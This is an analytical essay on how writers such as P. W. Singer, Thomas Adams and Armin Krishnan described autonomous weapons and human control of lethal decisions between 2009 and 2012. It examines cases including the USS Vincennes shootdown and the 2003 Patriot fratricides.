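# Humans leaving the loop: how scholars and campaigners described robot warfare, 2009–2012

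## What "the loop" meant, and which weapons existed in 2009

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats at the United Nations took up the subject in 2013, but the public argument took shape between 2009 and 2012 in a handful of books, articles and declarations by political scientists, philosophers, roboticists and campaigners. Most of these writers described people losing control of the decision to use force, but they disagreed about whether this was happening, whether anyone could stop it, and whether it was bad.

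Nearly all the scholars and campaigners described a human being as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop" of a weapon. The phrase already had separate histories in engineering and the armed forces, which led to some of the confusion in the later debate.

### Where the phrase comes from

In engineering, a control loop is a process that corrects itself. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again, so the result of each action feeds into the next. A person can do one of the steps. An anti-aircraft gunner sees how far the sight is off the target, turns a wheel to close the gap, and looks again. Engineers in the mid-twentieth century studied gunners and pilots as components with a reaction time and an error rate, and "man in the loop" came to mean a system in which a person does part of the work.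 The phrase has no moral meaning in that usage. If a radar and a motor can do the gunner's part faster, an engineer has good reason to replace the gunner with them.

The military loop is a cycle of sensing, deciding and shooting. The best-known version comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who divided combat into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (the "OODA loop"). In a dogfight, the pilot who completes the cycle faster leaves the other responding to a situation that has already changed. Officers apply similar cycles to targeting, where someone finds a target, decides whether to attack it, fires, and checks the result. Arguments about robots and "the loop" are usually about whether a person still makes the decision in this targeting cycle.

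Colonel Lee Fetterman, who managed requirements for the US Army's robot programme, called it a moral imperative that soldiers keep the "decide" function. In *Who decides*, a 2007 Armed Forces Journal article by Major Daniel L. Davis, he accepted that robots could detect a target, deliver the ordnance and assess the effect. In Afghanistan he had used a small unarmed robot, the PackBot, to look inside buildings before his soldiers entered, which spared civilians too. But he worried about a machine making the decision, because he had relied on intuition to make it in Iraq. After a firefight there, his men were about to storm a walled courtyard when he heard women and children inside. He had no evidence that the fighters were gone, but he was convinced they were, so he told the squad leader to wait and went in with an interpreter. He found a woman, a toddler and a baby.

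The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that by 2047 technology could shorten the whole OODA loop to microseconds or nanoseconds, reducing its four steps to "perceive and act". A person needs roughly a fifth of a second, or 200,000 microseconds, to react to anything. Nobody can decide within a cycle that short, though a person could still set its terms beforehand or call it off afterwards.

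### In, on and out

A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each use of force before the weapon fires. The phrase often appears as "man in the loop" in texts of the period. The Predator drone is the familiar example. A crew on the ground watches its video, and one of them must fire each missile. An uncrewed weapon that a person steers and fires from a distance, as with the Predator, is called tele-operated.

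A human is *on the loop* when a weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980, works this way in its automatic mode. Its radar searches for incoming missiles, its computer ranks them by threat, and the gun fires without waiting for an order. The sailor at the console can, in principle, break off the engagement. But an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers a mile, roughly the gun's range, in a little over five seconds. The sailor therefore has only a veto over what the machine has already proposed or begun, and very little time to use it.

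A human is *out of the loop* when the weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the attack or being able to intervene. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, comes close to a pure case. Soldiers launch it from a truck towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there until it detects a radar signal of the right kind, then dives on the source without anyone's approval. The landmine is a much older and cruder weapon that is similar in this respect, since the person who lays it doesn't choose who steps on it.

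The American Security Project, a Washington research group, uses the OODA loop to sort weapons into the same three classes, and it too gives Phalanx as its example of "on the loop". Its definition of "in the loop" is looser, because it allows data from software to be used to select targets as long as a human is in command, as in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme in which software searches drone video for Islamic State targets and passes them to people. Under the stricter definition, Maven counts as "in the loop" only if those people then approve each strike.

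The terms also describe how a crew is using a weapon at a given moment, more than they describe the weapon itself. Phalanx is no longer "on the loop" when its crew switches off the automatic mode. Aegis, the US Navy's larger ship-defence system, has four modes, which P. W. Singer discusses in his book. The number of weapons each person controls also matters. The US Air Force planned for "swarms", in which one pilot would direct many aircraft on missions that could include lethal ones. That pilot would be in the loop of the mission, but whether the pilot would be in the loop of each shot depends on how many shots there are and who approves them.

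### The armed robots of 2009

The robot weapons in the news in 2009 were drones, mainly the American Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, which flew over Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan. American crews had used armed Predators in combat since October 2001, and the Reaper, which carried heavier bombs, joined them in 2007. Usually, a small Air Force team near the war zone launched the aircraft and then passed control by satellite to a pilot and a sensor operator, often in Nevada. The pilot fired the missile while the sensor operator held the laser on the target. Critics objected to the strikes, particularly to their secrecy and the civilian deaths, but the drones did not choose their own targets.

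Even in flight, the aircraft were not very autonomous, and the US Air Force planned to automate the routine work first. In May 2009 it was still planning to demonstrate automatic take-off and landing for the Reaper by the autumn of 2010. It also wanted, in the near term, to let one crew handle several drones at once, with a "man in the loop", and expected this to cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40 per cent.

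The Air Force's official vocabulary also reflected the human role in these systems. A speaker in the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Wings & Things Guest Lecture Series* explained that the service called the aircraft alone a "remotely piloted aircraft" and reserved "unmanned aircraft system" for the whole arrangement, including ground stations and personnel. *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that when the Air Force presented its plan, General William Fraser, the vice chief of staff, said "highly skilled airmen" were at the heart of these systems. The Air Force had its own reasons to emphasize people, including pilots' careers, but the description was accurate in 2009.

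There were few armed ground robots. SWORDS was a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun on top, which a soldier drove and fired by radio while watching its camera feeds. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, and by most accounts they never fired in combat. The Army also planned a bigger armed robot under Future Combat Systems, a modernisation programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. Colonel Emmett Schaill, who commanded the unit testing the programme's equipment, told Armed Forces Journal that the robot would extend a soldier's reach but would not go on missions independently.

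The weapons that could fire by themselves were older and attracted much less attention. Phalanx had been at sea for almost three decades, and from 2005 the US Army used a land version in Iraq against rockets and mortar shells. The Patriot air-defence missile also had an automatic mode. These systems guarded ships or bases against fast objects, where mistaking the target was less likely than in a street, although Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. They showed that armed forces would let a machine fire by itself when people were too slow, but they were poor evidence that a machine could tell a fighter from a civilian, which was the main issue in the later argument.

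### Thomas Adams and the decline of human decision-making

Thomas K. Adams (2001) had already argued that Phalanx was the beginning of something much larger. Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, published *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* in the winter 2001–02 issue of *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. He claimed that people would lose control of combat because it would become more than they could manage. Singer and the roboticist Ronald Arkin both quote the article but draw opposite lessons from it.

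Adams wrote that until recently all war had taken place in "human space", the analyst Robert J. Bunker's term for the battlefield that human senses can take in. Gunpowder only helped people throw things harder at enemies they could see and hear. Radar was a real break, because it let crews fire at an image on a screen, and later weapons moved more of the fighting to where people could not follow it unaided. Cruise missiles carried out missions that had once needed a pilot, and Phalanx went further by handling everything from the search to the assessment of the kill. Munitions that could recognise their own targets were under development.

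Adams then forecast that coming systems would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" and would create an environment "too complex for humans to direct". He put automated information systems first among the causes, ahead of any particular weapon. He argued that computers were nowhere near their theoretical limits, and imagined a molecular computer the size of a grain of salt with the power of a hundred personal computers. Cheap machines of that kind would turn weapons into "intelligence agents" that search for targets, analyse them, help with the decision to attack, pick the munition and report back. He also saw a motive to remove people, because they were arguably the most valuable and most vulnerable part of any weapon system, and the hardest to accommodate.

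The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, maintained that technology could equip the warrior but never replace him. Adams answered that the difference between a machine that assists in an attack decision and one that makes it "is a matter of programming". If he was right, a system that recommends targets needs only a software change to fire on them, and no technical barrier would force a government to stop and think before moving from "in the loop" to "out of the loop".

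Adams's argument is hard to dispute on whether a machine can pull the trigger, but weaker on whether it can judge when to. A program that fires on its own recommendation is no more reliable than the recommendation, and whether software can recognise a civilian depends on perception and understanding. The argument also does not address the position Fetterman took a few years later, that soldiers should leave the capability unused even if they had it. Adams replied to people who said machines could not decide, but he offered less to those who said machines should not, beyond his expectation that the need for speed would make their objections irrelevant.

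His evidence for the pace of change also needs some care. In mid-2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee added $246.3 million to a defence bill for unmanned combat systems. It wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The armed forces fell far short of both goals. Even meeting them would not have shown that people were deciding less, because a person can still control an unmanned vehicle remotely, as with the Predator. The speed argument fits missile defence well but is much weaker for a drone crew that watches one house for hours.

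Adams's article benefited from its timing. In December 2001, two months into the war in Afghanistan, President George W. Bush said in a speech at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, that the military did not have enough unmanned vehicles. Paul Mann's report for *Aviation Week and Space Technology*, which I. M. Esperto (2001) reposted on a pilots' forum the next day, discussed the speech alongside Adams's forecast, under a headline about the president's faith in "autonomous weapons". Bush had named the Predator and the Global Hawk, a surveillance aircraft, but neither was an autonomous weapon. *Parameters* reprinted Adams's article in its last issue of 2011.

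### What the armed forces said, and the texts to come

The official line in the United States was that a human would stay in the loop whenever a weapon killed. It rested mostly on assurances from officers and officials, and the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons only in November 2012. The Air Force plan of May 2009 already had people moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions and keep the ability to override. The service's civilian and military heads approved the plan on 23 June, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). Under the plan, machines could make lethal decisions only after leaders had resolved the legal and ethical questions, a condition that matters for judging how the roboticist Noel Sharkey read such plans.

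The texts that shaped the argument came out in this order:

- 2007 to 2012: Noel Sharkey's articles against letting machines choose targets
- January 2009: P. W. Singer, *Wired for War*
- 2009: Armin Krishnan, *Killer Robots*; Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, *Moral Machines*; Ronald Arkin, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*
- September 2009: the founding statement of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that is easy to confuse with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)
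- September 2010: ICRAC's Berlin workshop and statement
- 2011 and 2012: several restatements of the claim that humans were leaving the loop
- November 2012: Human Rights Watch, *Losing Humanity*, in which the campaign group sorted robot weapons into three classes by the human's place in the loop

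## P. W. Singer's "Wired for War": the human role has already shrunk

P. W. Singer, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, spent four years on *Wired for War*. He interviewed robot designers, drone pilots, generals, human rights activists and Iraqi insurgents. Most of the book's 22 chapters are about how robots will affect armies, politics and public opinion, but chapter six, "Always in the Loop?", is about who decides to fire. Singer (2009) summarized the argument in *In the Loop?*, an article Brookings published that January. Adams had forecast in 2001 that people would lose control of combat. Singer claimed that they had been giving it up for decades and that the phrase "in the loop" had made this easier to overlook.

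### A slogan and its history

When Singer asked about armed robots that might act by themselves, specialists and officers tended to change the subject or answer in absolutes. Eliot Cohen, a military scholar who had worked in the State Department under George W. Bush, told him that people would always want humans in the loop. An Air Force captain made much the same promise in his service's journal. Noah Shachtman, who edited *Wired* magazine's military coverage, thought the line had begun to sound like brainwashing, but he also suggested, more kindly, that shooting things is what armed forces do and nobody in them is eager to hand that to a machine. Singer thinks the people who gave these assurances kept saying "in the loop" while the human role it described changed, though he does not suggest that they were lying.

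Singer's history starts with the Norden bombsight of the Second World War. On a B-17 bomber, the sight used height, speed and trajectory to calculate when to release the bombs, which was too complex for a person to work out in the time available. He then moves to the 1991 Gulf War, when Captain Doug Fries, the radar navigator of a B-52, described how the navigation computer opened the bomb bay doors and dropped the weapons "into the dark".

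These two examples prove less than Singer wants them to. In both, people had already picked the target, and the computer only determined when to release the bomb. The bombardier had left the engineer's loop of measuring and correcting, but commanders still made the decision in the targeting cycle. Automating the release was not a step towards automating target selection. It did get crews used to a machine performing the last physical act, which may have made later automation easier to accept.

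### The four modes of Aegis

Aegis is better evidence, because changing its settings changes who picks the target. The US Navy introduced the system in the 1980s. Here are the four modes that Singer describes, set against the scale of in, on and out of the loop:

| Mode | Who does what, in Singer's account | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | People work with the computer to judge when to shoot and at what | In the loop |
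| Automatic special | People set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out | On the loop |
| Automatic | Operators receive the data, but the system works without them | On the loop |
| Casualty | The system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit | On the loop while someone can still override it, otherwise out of the loop |

People can override Aegis in any of these modes, so a working crew is never fully out of the loop. Of the two middle modes, automatic special requires someone to have at least thought about priorities beforehand, while in automatic the crew may only watch. The biggest change is from semi-automatic to the other modes, because a person no longer approves each shot. A sailor can make that change with a setting, perhaps in the middle of a battle, and it isn't visible from outside the ship. An official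 who said that Aegis kept humans in the loop could be right about only one of the four modes.

### Iran Air Flight 655

Singer argues that the power to override often makes no difference in practice. His main example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iran Air passenger jet over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, 66 of them children. In his telling, the Navy had designed the ship's Aegis system to fight Soviet bombers over the open North Atlantic, and it worked badly in skies crowded with airliners. The computer gave the jet an icon that made it look like an Iranian F-14 fighter. The plane's steady course and radio signals showed that it was civilian, but the crew trusted the computer more. Although Aegis was in semi-automatic mode, the one with the least autonomy, none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew would challenge it,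 and they authorised it to fire. Singer adds that the ship could fire without asking more senior officers only because the Navy had so much confidence in Aegis.

The official inquiry gives a different account of the computer. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team could reconstruct from the ship's data tapes, second by second, what each operator's screen had shown. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) combines his findings with comments from General George Crist, the regional commander, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The tapes support Singer's account of the aircraft. Flight 655 was in its assigned airway, sent a civilian code, and climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it.

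The F-14 label, however, came from a sailor. Warships send out a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Early in the flight, a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s appeared briefly on one operator's set. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. The airliner had never sent the code. The operator had aimed his query at Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew on, so he may have picked up another aircraft's reply. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a matter for human judgement.

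The crew's mistake about altitude was harder to explain. In the last minutes a petty officer repeatedly reported that the plane was descending fast towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might, although his own screen showed it climbing. Crist could find no logical explanation and turned to a Navy medical team's opinion that stress and fatigue had led the man to reject information that did not fit what he already believed. The captain's adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the screen in front of him. He later testified that the data had meant nothing to him because he had reacted to people he had served with and thought reliable. This is close to the reverse of Singer's version, since the crew trusted one another over a computer that was right.

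Fogarty's findings differ from Singer's story in other ways too. One officer did suggest that the plane might be a commercial airliner. Captain Will Rogers did consult his superior, who agreed that he could fire but told him to warn the aircraft first. Rogers had said he would engage at 20 nautical miles, but he held off at that range, against his adviser's recommendation, and turned the firing key only when the plane was about ten miles away. All this took about seven minutes, during which his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

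The U.S. Department of Defense was judging its own officers and a weapon it had good reason to protect, and Crowe put the main blame on Iran. But the findings on altitude rest on recorded data and reflect badly on the crew. Crowe and Crist disagreed on how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile anyway, because it was unidentified, approaching from a military airfield during a battle, and ignoring warnings. If Crowe was right, short decision time and the rules for self-defence explain more of what happened than any misreading by people or machines.

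Aegis still contributed to the error. Its large command screens could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended adding a sign for "ascending" or "descending". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a worse flaw. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about the airliner by its old number, he heard that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. This account is hard to reconcile with Crist's, in which a petty officer misreported what his own screen showed, but the two may describe different reports.

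The same history contains a better example of Singer's point than the one he used. Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides watched the plane climb on his own radar and concluded it was an airliner. He assumed the Aegis cruiser had better information, so he kept his assessment to himself.

Singer wrote that the human "in the loop" on the Vincennes had held only a veto. In Harper's' *Prepare for the Robot Wars*, an interview about the book, he called it "mere veto power" and applied the description to many of the most sophisticated systems. It is wrong for the Vincennes, because Rogers had to turn a key to launch the missiles, and he had already declined once. The nearest thing he had to a veto was over his crew. Crist noted that Rogers ran his ship by "command by negation", in which subordinates go ahead unless the captain objects, and that this made him even more dependent on what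 his adviser told him.

So a human can hold full authority over each shot and still not control the outcome, if his information is false. This weakens the official assurance that a human would always be in the loop, but for a different reason from Singer's. The roboticist Ronald Arkin used the same shooting to argue that stressed people are the problem and that a machine might do better.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

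Singer's other case, the two allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down during the invasion of Iraq, is better supported. He writes that the system had classified them as Iraqi rockets and that the crews, with only a few seconds to respond, accepted its classification. According to the U.S. Army (2004), the aircraft were a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado, and three airmen died.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, confirmed the central claim. The software had mistaken one plane for a ballistic missile and the other for a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot batteries ran on a "largely automatic" procedure, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this made sense against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq mounted none. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some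 41,000 sorties. Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which fits two aircraft out of eleven targets.

"Veto power" is a fair description here, but Singer's explanation, that crews were unwilling to use the veto against a computer they thought superior, is too psychological. The board found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed very badly, and that a battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports from an Army briefing that for 12 years the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly against ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking everything else in the sky had deteriorated. An officer who lacks both the information and the practice cannot do much with a veto, however willing he is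 to use it. The board admitted that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes.

### How one exception leads to the next

Singer attributes the change to a series of mostly practical pressures, and does not think anyone set out to remove people from the decision. The most general is that the armed forces want more capable robots. A robot that can learn and react will do its job better, but they do not want it to be too creative. Robert Epstein, a psychologist and artificial intelligence expert, told Singer he doubted anyone could limit such machines once they were really capable.

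The armed forces also want to save personnel, which remote control does only if one person can supervise several machines. Under the Army's Future Combat Systems plan, two people would jointly supervise ten land robots, which would carry out delegated tasks by themselves but still need permission to fire. Singer reports that performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when one operator controlled two aircraft, and that a NATO study described the goal of one operator for several vehicles as very ambitious at best. He does not say who measured the 50 per cent or what counted as performance. If the figure is roughly right, one operator achieves no more with two aircraft than with one, and the saving disappears. Singer expects the services to respond by letting the machines do more rather than by going back to one operator for each aircraft.

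A robot that needs permission also needs a working radio link, which an enemy can cut. Officers told Singer that they disliked taking humans out of the loop but needed a backup plan for a robot "fighting blind". The robot could stop or go home when it loses the link, but Singer does not discuss this option. Presumably the officers would object that anyone with a cheap jammer could then disable an expensive force.

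Sometimes the person is too slow even when the link works. C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx, was already firing without a human command in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009) describes a version of the small PackBot robot that uses sound detectors and lasers to find a sniper who has just fired, then marks him with an infrared beam. The sniper may get away in the seconds it takes a person to decide whether to shoot. One officer told Singer that a machine that can hit a man with a laser range finder can also hit him with a bullet.

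One exception is returning fire. Shachtman observed that people feel differently about "the counterpunch than the punch". Gordon Johnson of the Army's Joint Forces Command was enthusiastic about the idea. He said that anyone who shot at American forces would probably be dead before he could drop his weapon and run, and that enemies would not want to lose lives to destroy machines.

Each of these exceptions makes the next one easier to defend. An army starts with the rule that a person approves every shot. To save personnel, it then gives each person several robots, which have to do more by themselves. Approval comes over a radio from a busy operator, so commanders allow robots to fire without it when the radio fails. Once a robot may fire when its link is dead, it is hard to explain why it should wait when the link works but the answer would come too late. The robots then build up a record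 of success. John Tirpak, the editor of Air Force Magazine, expected that machines with a record of finding the right targets "will be trusted".

This is a convincing account of how an institution can abandon a rule without ever deciding to, but some of the steps are easier to take than others. C-RAM fires at shells in the air, while a robot that returns fire has to work out which of several people near the sound of a shot pulled the trigger. A robot also has less need to fire quickly, because a soldier returns fire to stay alive, while only money is lost if a robot is destroyed. Singer uses this point in his article on the laws of war, noting that a robot could enter a room and shoot only at someone who shot first, without endangering a soldier.

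A record of success can also mislead. The Patriots probably hit all nine of the ballistic missiles they engaged, but that did not show how they would treat friendly aircraft. In *Wired for War*, a Carnegie Council talk that shares the book's title, Singer (2009) described a plainer failure, in which a "software glitch" made a South African anti-aircraft gun fire in a circle, killing nine soldiers.

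### What the Pentagon documents prove

Singer supports his suspicion of the official line with documents from inside the Pentagon:

- 2004: Army research on armed ground robots found that a "quickdraw" response made them much more effective than an unarmed version, which had to call on other units to fire.
- 2005: a Joint Forces Command report, *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, suggested that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years.
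- 2006: a study by the Defense Safety Working Group, part of the defence secretary's office, considered calming fears of killer robots by letting armed autonomous systems destroy enemy weapons but not the people suspected of using them.
- 2007: the Army asked for proposals for a system that could carry out "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention".
- 2008: the Navy circulated research called *Concept for the Operation of Armed Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield*.

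These documents show that several parts of the Pentagon thought seriously for years about weapons that fire without approval, while officials assured people that a human would always be in the loop. One Joint Forces Command document even put the idea in its subtitle.

They do not show that anyone had decided to build or use one. The 2005 report contained a forecast, the 2007 request was for information on what companies could offer, and the Navy's paper was a concept. The Army's 2004 finding, at least as Singer quotes it, compares an armed robot with an unarmed one, so it supports putting guns on robots but is little evidence about who should fire them. The 2006 idea is mixed evidence, because the group was looking for a limit as well as a permission. The limit was odd, since a robot that destroys a jeep is likely to kill the driver.

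Singer told Harper's that he had come across "gobs of programs" for taking humans out of the loop, but at the Carnegie Council he counted four research projects on armed autonomous systems. Even four is more than the slogan would lead one to expect, though a department that large studies many things it never puts into practice.

### Is it inevitable?

Singer concludes that autonomous armed robots are coming because they "make too much sense to the people that matter". He ends with a Special Operations officer who finds the prospect frightening and calls it inevitable.

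The pressures are real, but they establish only motives. The outcome is inevitable only if the machines also work and nobody with the power to refuse them does so. Singer's case that they will work relies on the growth of computing power, which he badly miscalculated at the Carnegie Council. He told the audience that computing power doubles every two years, so robots would have a billion times more of it within 25 years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 6,000 in 25 years and take about 60 years to reach a billion. Even with the right number, nobody could work out when software would be able to distinguish a fighter from a farmer. Asked by an audience member how future wars would play out, Singer said he was "really loath" to make long-term projections.

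Singer's history of military robots also contains evidence against inevitability. The Army planned to buy 780 Aquila drones for $560 million, but had spent more than $1 billion on a few prototypes when the programme ended in 1987. In 1980 the Army planned a robotic anti-tank vehicle, but Congress stopped it because it looked too small to fight Soviet tanks. The Army wrongly concluded that Congress objected to arming robots. Robert Finkelstein, a veteran robotics scientist, told Singer that this misunderstanding "kept weapons off for almost a decade". If a mistaken belief about what Congress wanted could do that, a law might do at least as much.

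Accidents have also created pressure to reverse the trend Singer describes. After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators back some of the control they had lost, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

Two weeks after the article that ended with "inevitable", Singer wrote that governments must either ban armed autonomous robots soon or start developing legal answers for them. So his forecast is easier to accept as a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who wanted international limits, argued against treating the outcome as settled.

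If governments did go ahead, Singer wanted robots to use only non-lethal weapons autonomously, with a human authorising any lethal shot. Taken literally, the rule would also cover C-RAM, and he does not say whether he would exempt it. He also wanted to limit a robot's right to defend itself. According to him, the Pentagon had already taken the legal position that its drones have this right, and that it goes beyond returning fire to include firing first at an anti-aircraft radar that "lights them up".

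Singer also wanted people to answer for what the machines did. In 2002 an American pilot over Afghanistan mistook a Canadian training exercise for hostile fire and dropped a bomb without permission, killing four soldiers. A hearing found him guilty of dereliction of duty. A Navy officer asked Singer whether the programmers, the squadron commander, or the senior commander who authorised its use would be accountable if an autonomous aircraft had done the same. Singer proposed keeping a record of authority from designer to field commander, and prosecuting a programmer whose error destroys a village or a commander who sends a robot where harm is foreseeable. Criminal liability for a programmer's honest mistake would be a large step, and he doesn't explain how a court would distinguish negligence from an ordinary bug.

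Singer thought the discussion had to be international because 43 countries were running military robotics programmes. It might lead to a narrower ban, for example on robots without metal parts, which terrorists could hide more easily. He was not hopeful about the timing, observing at the Carnegie Council that new laws of war tend to follow catastrophes, as the Geneva Conventions followed the Holocaust. When Harper's asked whether Congress had gone missing on the subject, he joked that he had read about such an institution in a musty old document.

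### How reviewers judged the book

In a review also titled *Wired for War*, Major Franklin D. Rosenblatt called the book "a masterpiece" and recommended it to military lawyers. He found its thesis convincing and thought Singer treated the risks fairly, including the human tendency to defer to a machine's judgement. But he pointed out that many of the machines the armed forces called robots did not live up to the name.

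Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist at George Mason University, was harder on the book in his 2009 review for American Scientist. He thought Singer spent the first 180 pages promoting the technology and then recovered his judgement. Rosenblatt also preferred the second half. Chapter six is in the first half, but it is much more sceptical than either man's description of that half suggests.

Gusterson also objected to Singer's praise for drones that can watch a house for hours. An operator thousands of miles away may see people running from the back door but cannot tell whether they are fighters or frightened residents. Gusterson cited an estimate by David Kilcullen, an adviser to General David Petraeus, that American drones had killed 14 Taliban and 700 civilians in Pakistan. Kilcullen gave the figure in a talk, and it may be far off. But a person had to fire each missile, and a human in the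 loop could still be badly wrong about the target, as on the Vincennes.

His broader complaint was that Singer had talked to too few critics outside the military and the robotics business, which made the book "largely an insider's critique". The same complaint applies to the argument about the loop. Most of the people Singer quotes in the article are officers, defence officials and journalists who cover the armed forces. They are reliable on what the armed forces want, but less so on what a parliament, a court or a treaty conference might refuse.

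## Two scholarly books of 2009: "Killer Robots" and "Moral Machines"

Singer described one long decline in the human role, whereas Armin Krishnan, a security scholar at the University of Texas at El Paso, described two steps in *Killer Robots* (2009). He expected armed forces to take people off the battlefield first, and thought they might later exclude people from most of the decision cycle too, in wars that robots fight at high speed. His publisher's summary states the first step firmly but says only that the second "may one day" follow.

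It makes sense to separate the two steps, because the United States had taken only the first with the Predator, whose pilots in Nevada still fired every missile.

### Why each step might happen

According to a review titled *Killer Robots* in the Central European Journal of International and Security Studies, Krishnan thought the first step came partly from growing respect for human life, which had made modern societies less willing to lose soldiers and led armies to look for ways to fight with fewer people. He also argued that robots draw no salary, feel no pain or fear, and could shoot more precisely than a soldier, and that using them in large numbers could reduce defence budgets substantially.

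The wish to save soldiers does little to explain the second step, from remote control to autonomy. Once the pilot is in Nevada, letting the aircraft decide for itself saves no more lives on his side. In a journal article the same year, Krishnan gave technical, economic and operational reasons why robotic weapons would become more autonomous.

The economic reason is the pressure to have one operator control several machines, which Singer had found in the US Army's plans. Dabringer and John Canning, a US Navy engineer, explained the costs in a chapter of *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (Dabringer 2010), a book of interviews from the Austrian defence ministry. Personnel are typically the largest expense over a system's lifetime, and armed drones can need more staff for their long watches. Taking people off the battlefield therefore adds costs, which commanders can reduce by giving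 each operator less to decide.

Krishnan described a dispute in the US Army between traditionalists and revolutionaries, with many commanders uneasy about a machine that decides and acts independently. He thought society's wishes would eventually overcome their resistance, which reverses the usual picture of armed forces wanting the weapons and civilians objecting. But the public wish he relied on was to avoid casualties, and because remote control already satisfies it, that wish gives voters no obvious reason to want the operator removed as well.

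His timetable was also too short. The article predicted that robotic weapons could largely replace human soldiers within one or two decades, and the first decade passed without this happening. Krishnan also reported that scientists expected robots with human or higher intelligence by 2030. His evidence for such dates included the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and the hope that IBM's Blue Brain project would lead to an artificial brain. The date for human-level intelligence matters less than it might seem, because Phalanx and the Harpy fire without it, so an army can take people out of the decision long before a machine can match their judgement.

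### Three degrees of autonomy

Krishnan used "autonomy" in the engineer's sense, in which a machine is autonomous if it can do its job with little or no supervision. That definition covers far more than weapons and would include a robot vacuum cleaner.

Writers often credit him with a scale of three degrees: pre-programmed, supervised and complete autonomy. Kees Homan, in *Will the human disappear in future warfare*, a lecture by a retired Dutch marine general, took the scale from pages 43 to 45 of *Killer Robots*. Here is his version, with the place of the human added:

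| Degree | What the machine does | Examples | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-programmed | Follows instructions from its designer or user | Mines, smart bombs, cruise missiles, Phalanx | A person picks the cruise missile's target, but Phalanx and the mine choose their own |
| Supervised | Does most things by itself and refers unusual situations to an operator | Predator, Reaper | Normally the operator |
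| Complete | Needs no human input, and can often learn and change its behaviour | Experimental robots only | The machine |

Krishnan's scale does not show how much control a person keeps over the decision to fire. Phalanx, which fires by itself, is in the lowest category, and the Predator, which cannot, is one step higher. The scale measures how varied and flexible a machine's behaviour is, and an aircraft that finds its own way behaves more flexibly than a gun that shoots at anything fast and incoming. "Supervised" is the most misleading label because it suggests a human on the loop, while Homan's operator controls the targeting and the release of the weapon and is therefore in the loop.

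The three degrees come from Krishnan's book, but he did not keep to them. In a May 2013 article on the international relations website E-IR, he called autonomy a spectrum that is hard to define and used a different scale. The first kind of weapon attacks a particular target that a person has chosen, as a cruise missile does. The second follows fixed rules, such as attacking only targets with certain features in a certain area. The third learns by trial and error. This scale is much closer to the argument about the loop, because the main difference between its first two kinds is whether a person or the machine picks the target.

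### The law and the landmine

Krishnan's publisher wrote that engineers would no doubt solve the technical problems and that legal and ethical concerns were likely to be the greatest obstacles. Krishnan's main legal concern on E-IR was distinction, the rule that armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. He thought that a weapon with fixed rules could obey the law if its builders included the right safeguards, but that an enemy who worked out the rules could easily defeat it, so it would be of little use for attacking a capable opponent. A machine that learns would be harder to outwit, but its engineers could not predict what it would do. He also doubted that any military would want a weapon that might question its orders.

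Automated defences worried him less because they had existed since the early 1980s and usually operated where there were few civilians, such as closed borders and the high seas. He added that a machine better at telling targets apart could spare more civilians.

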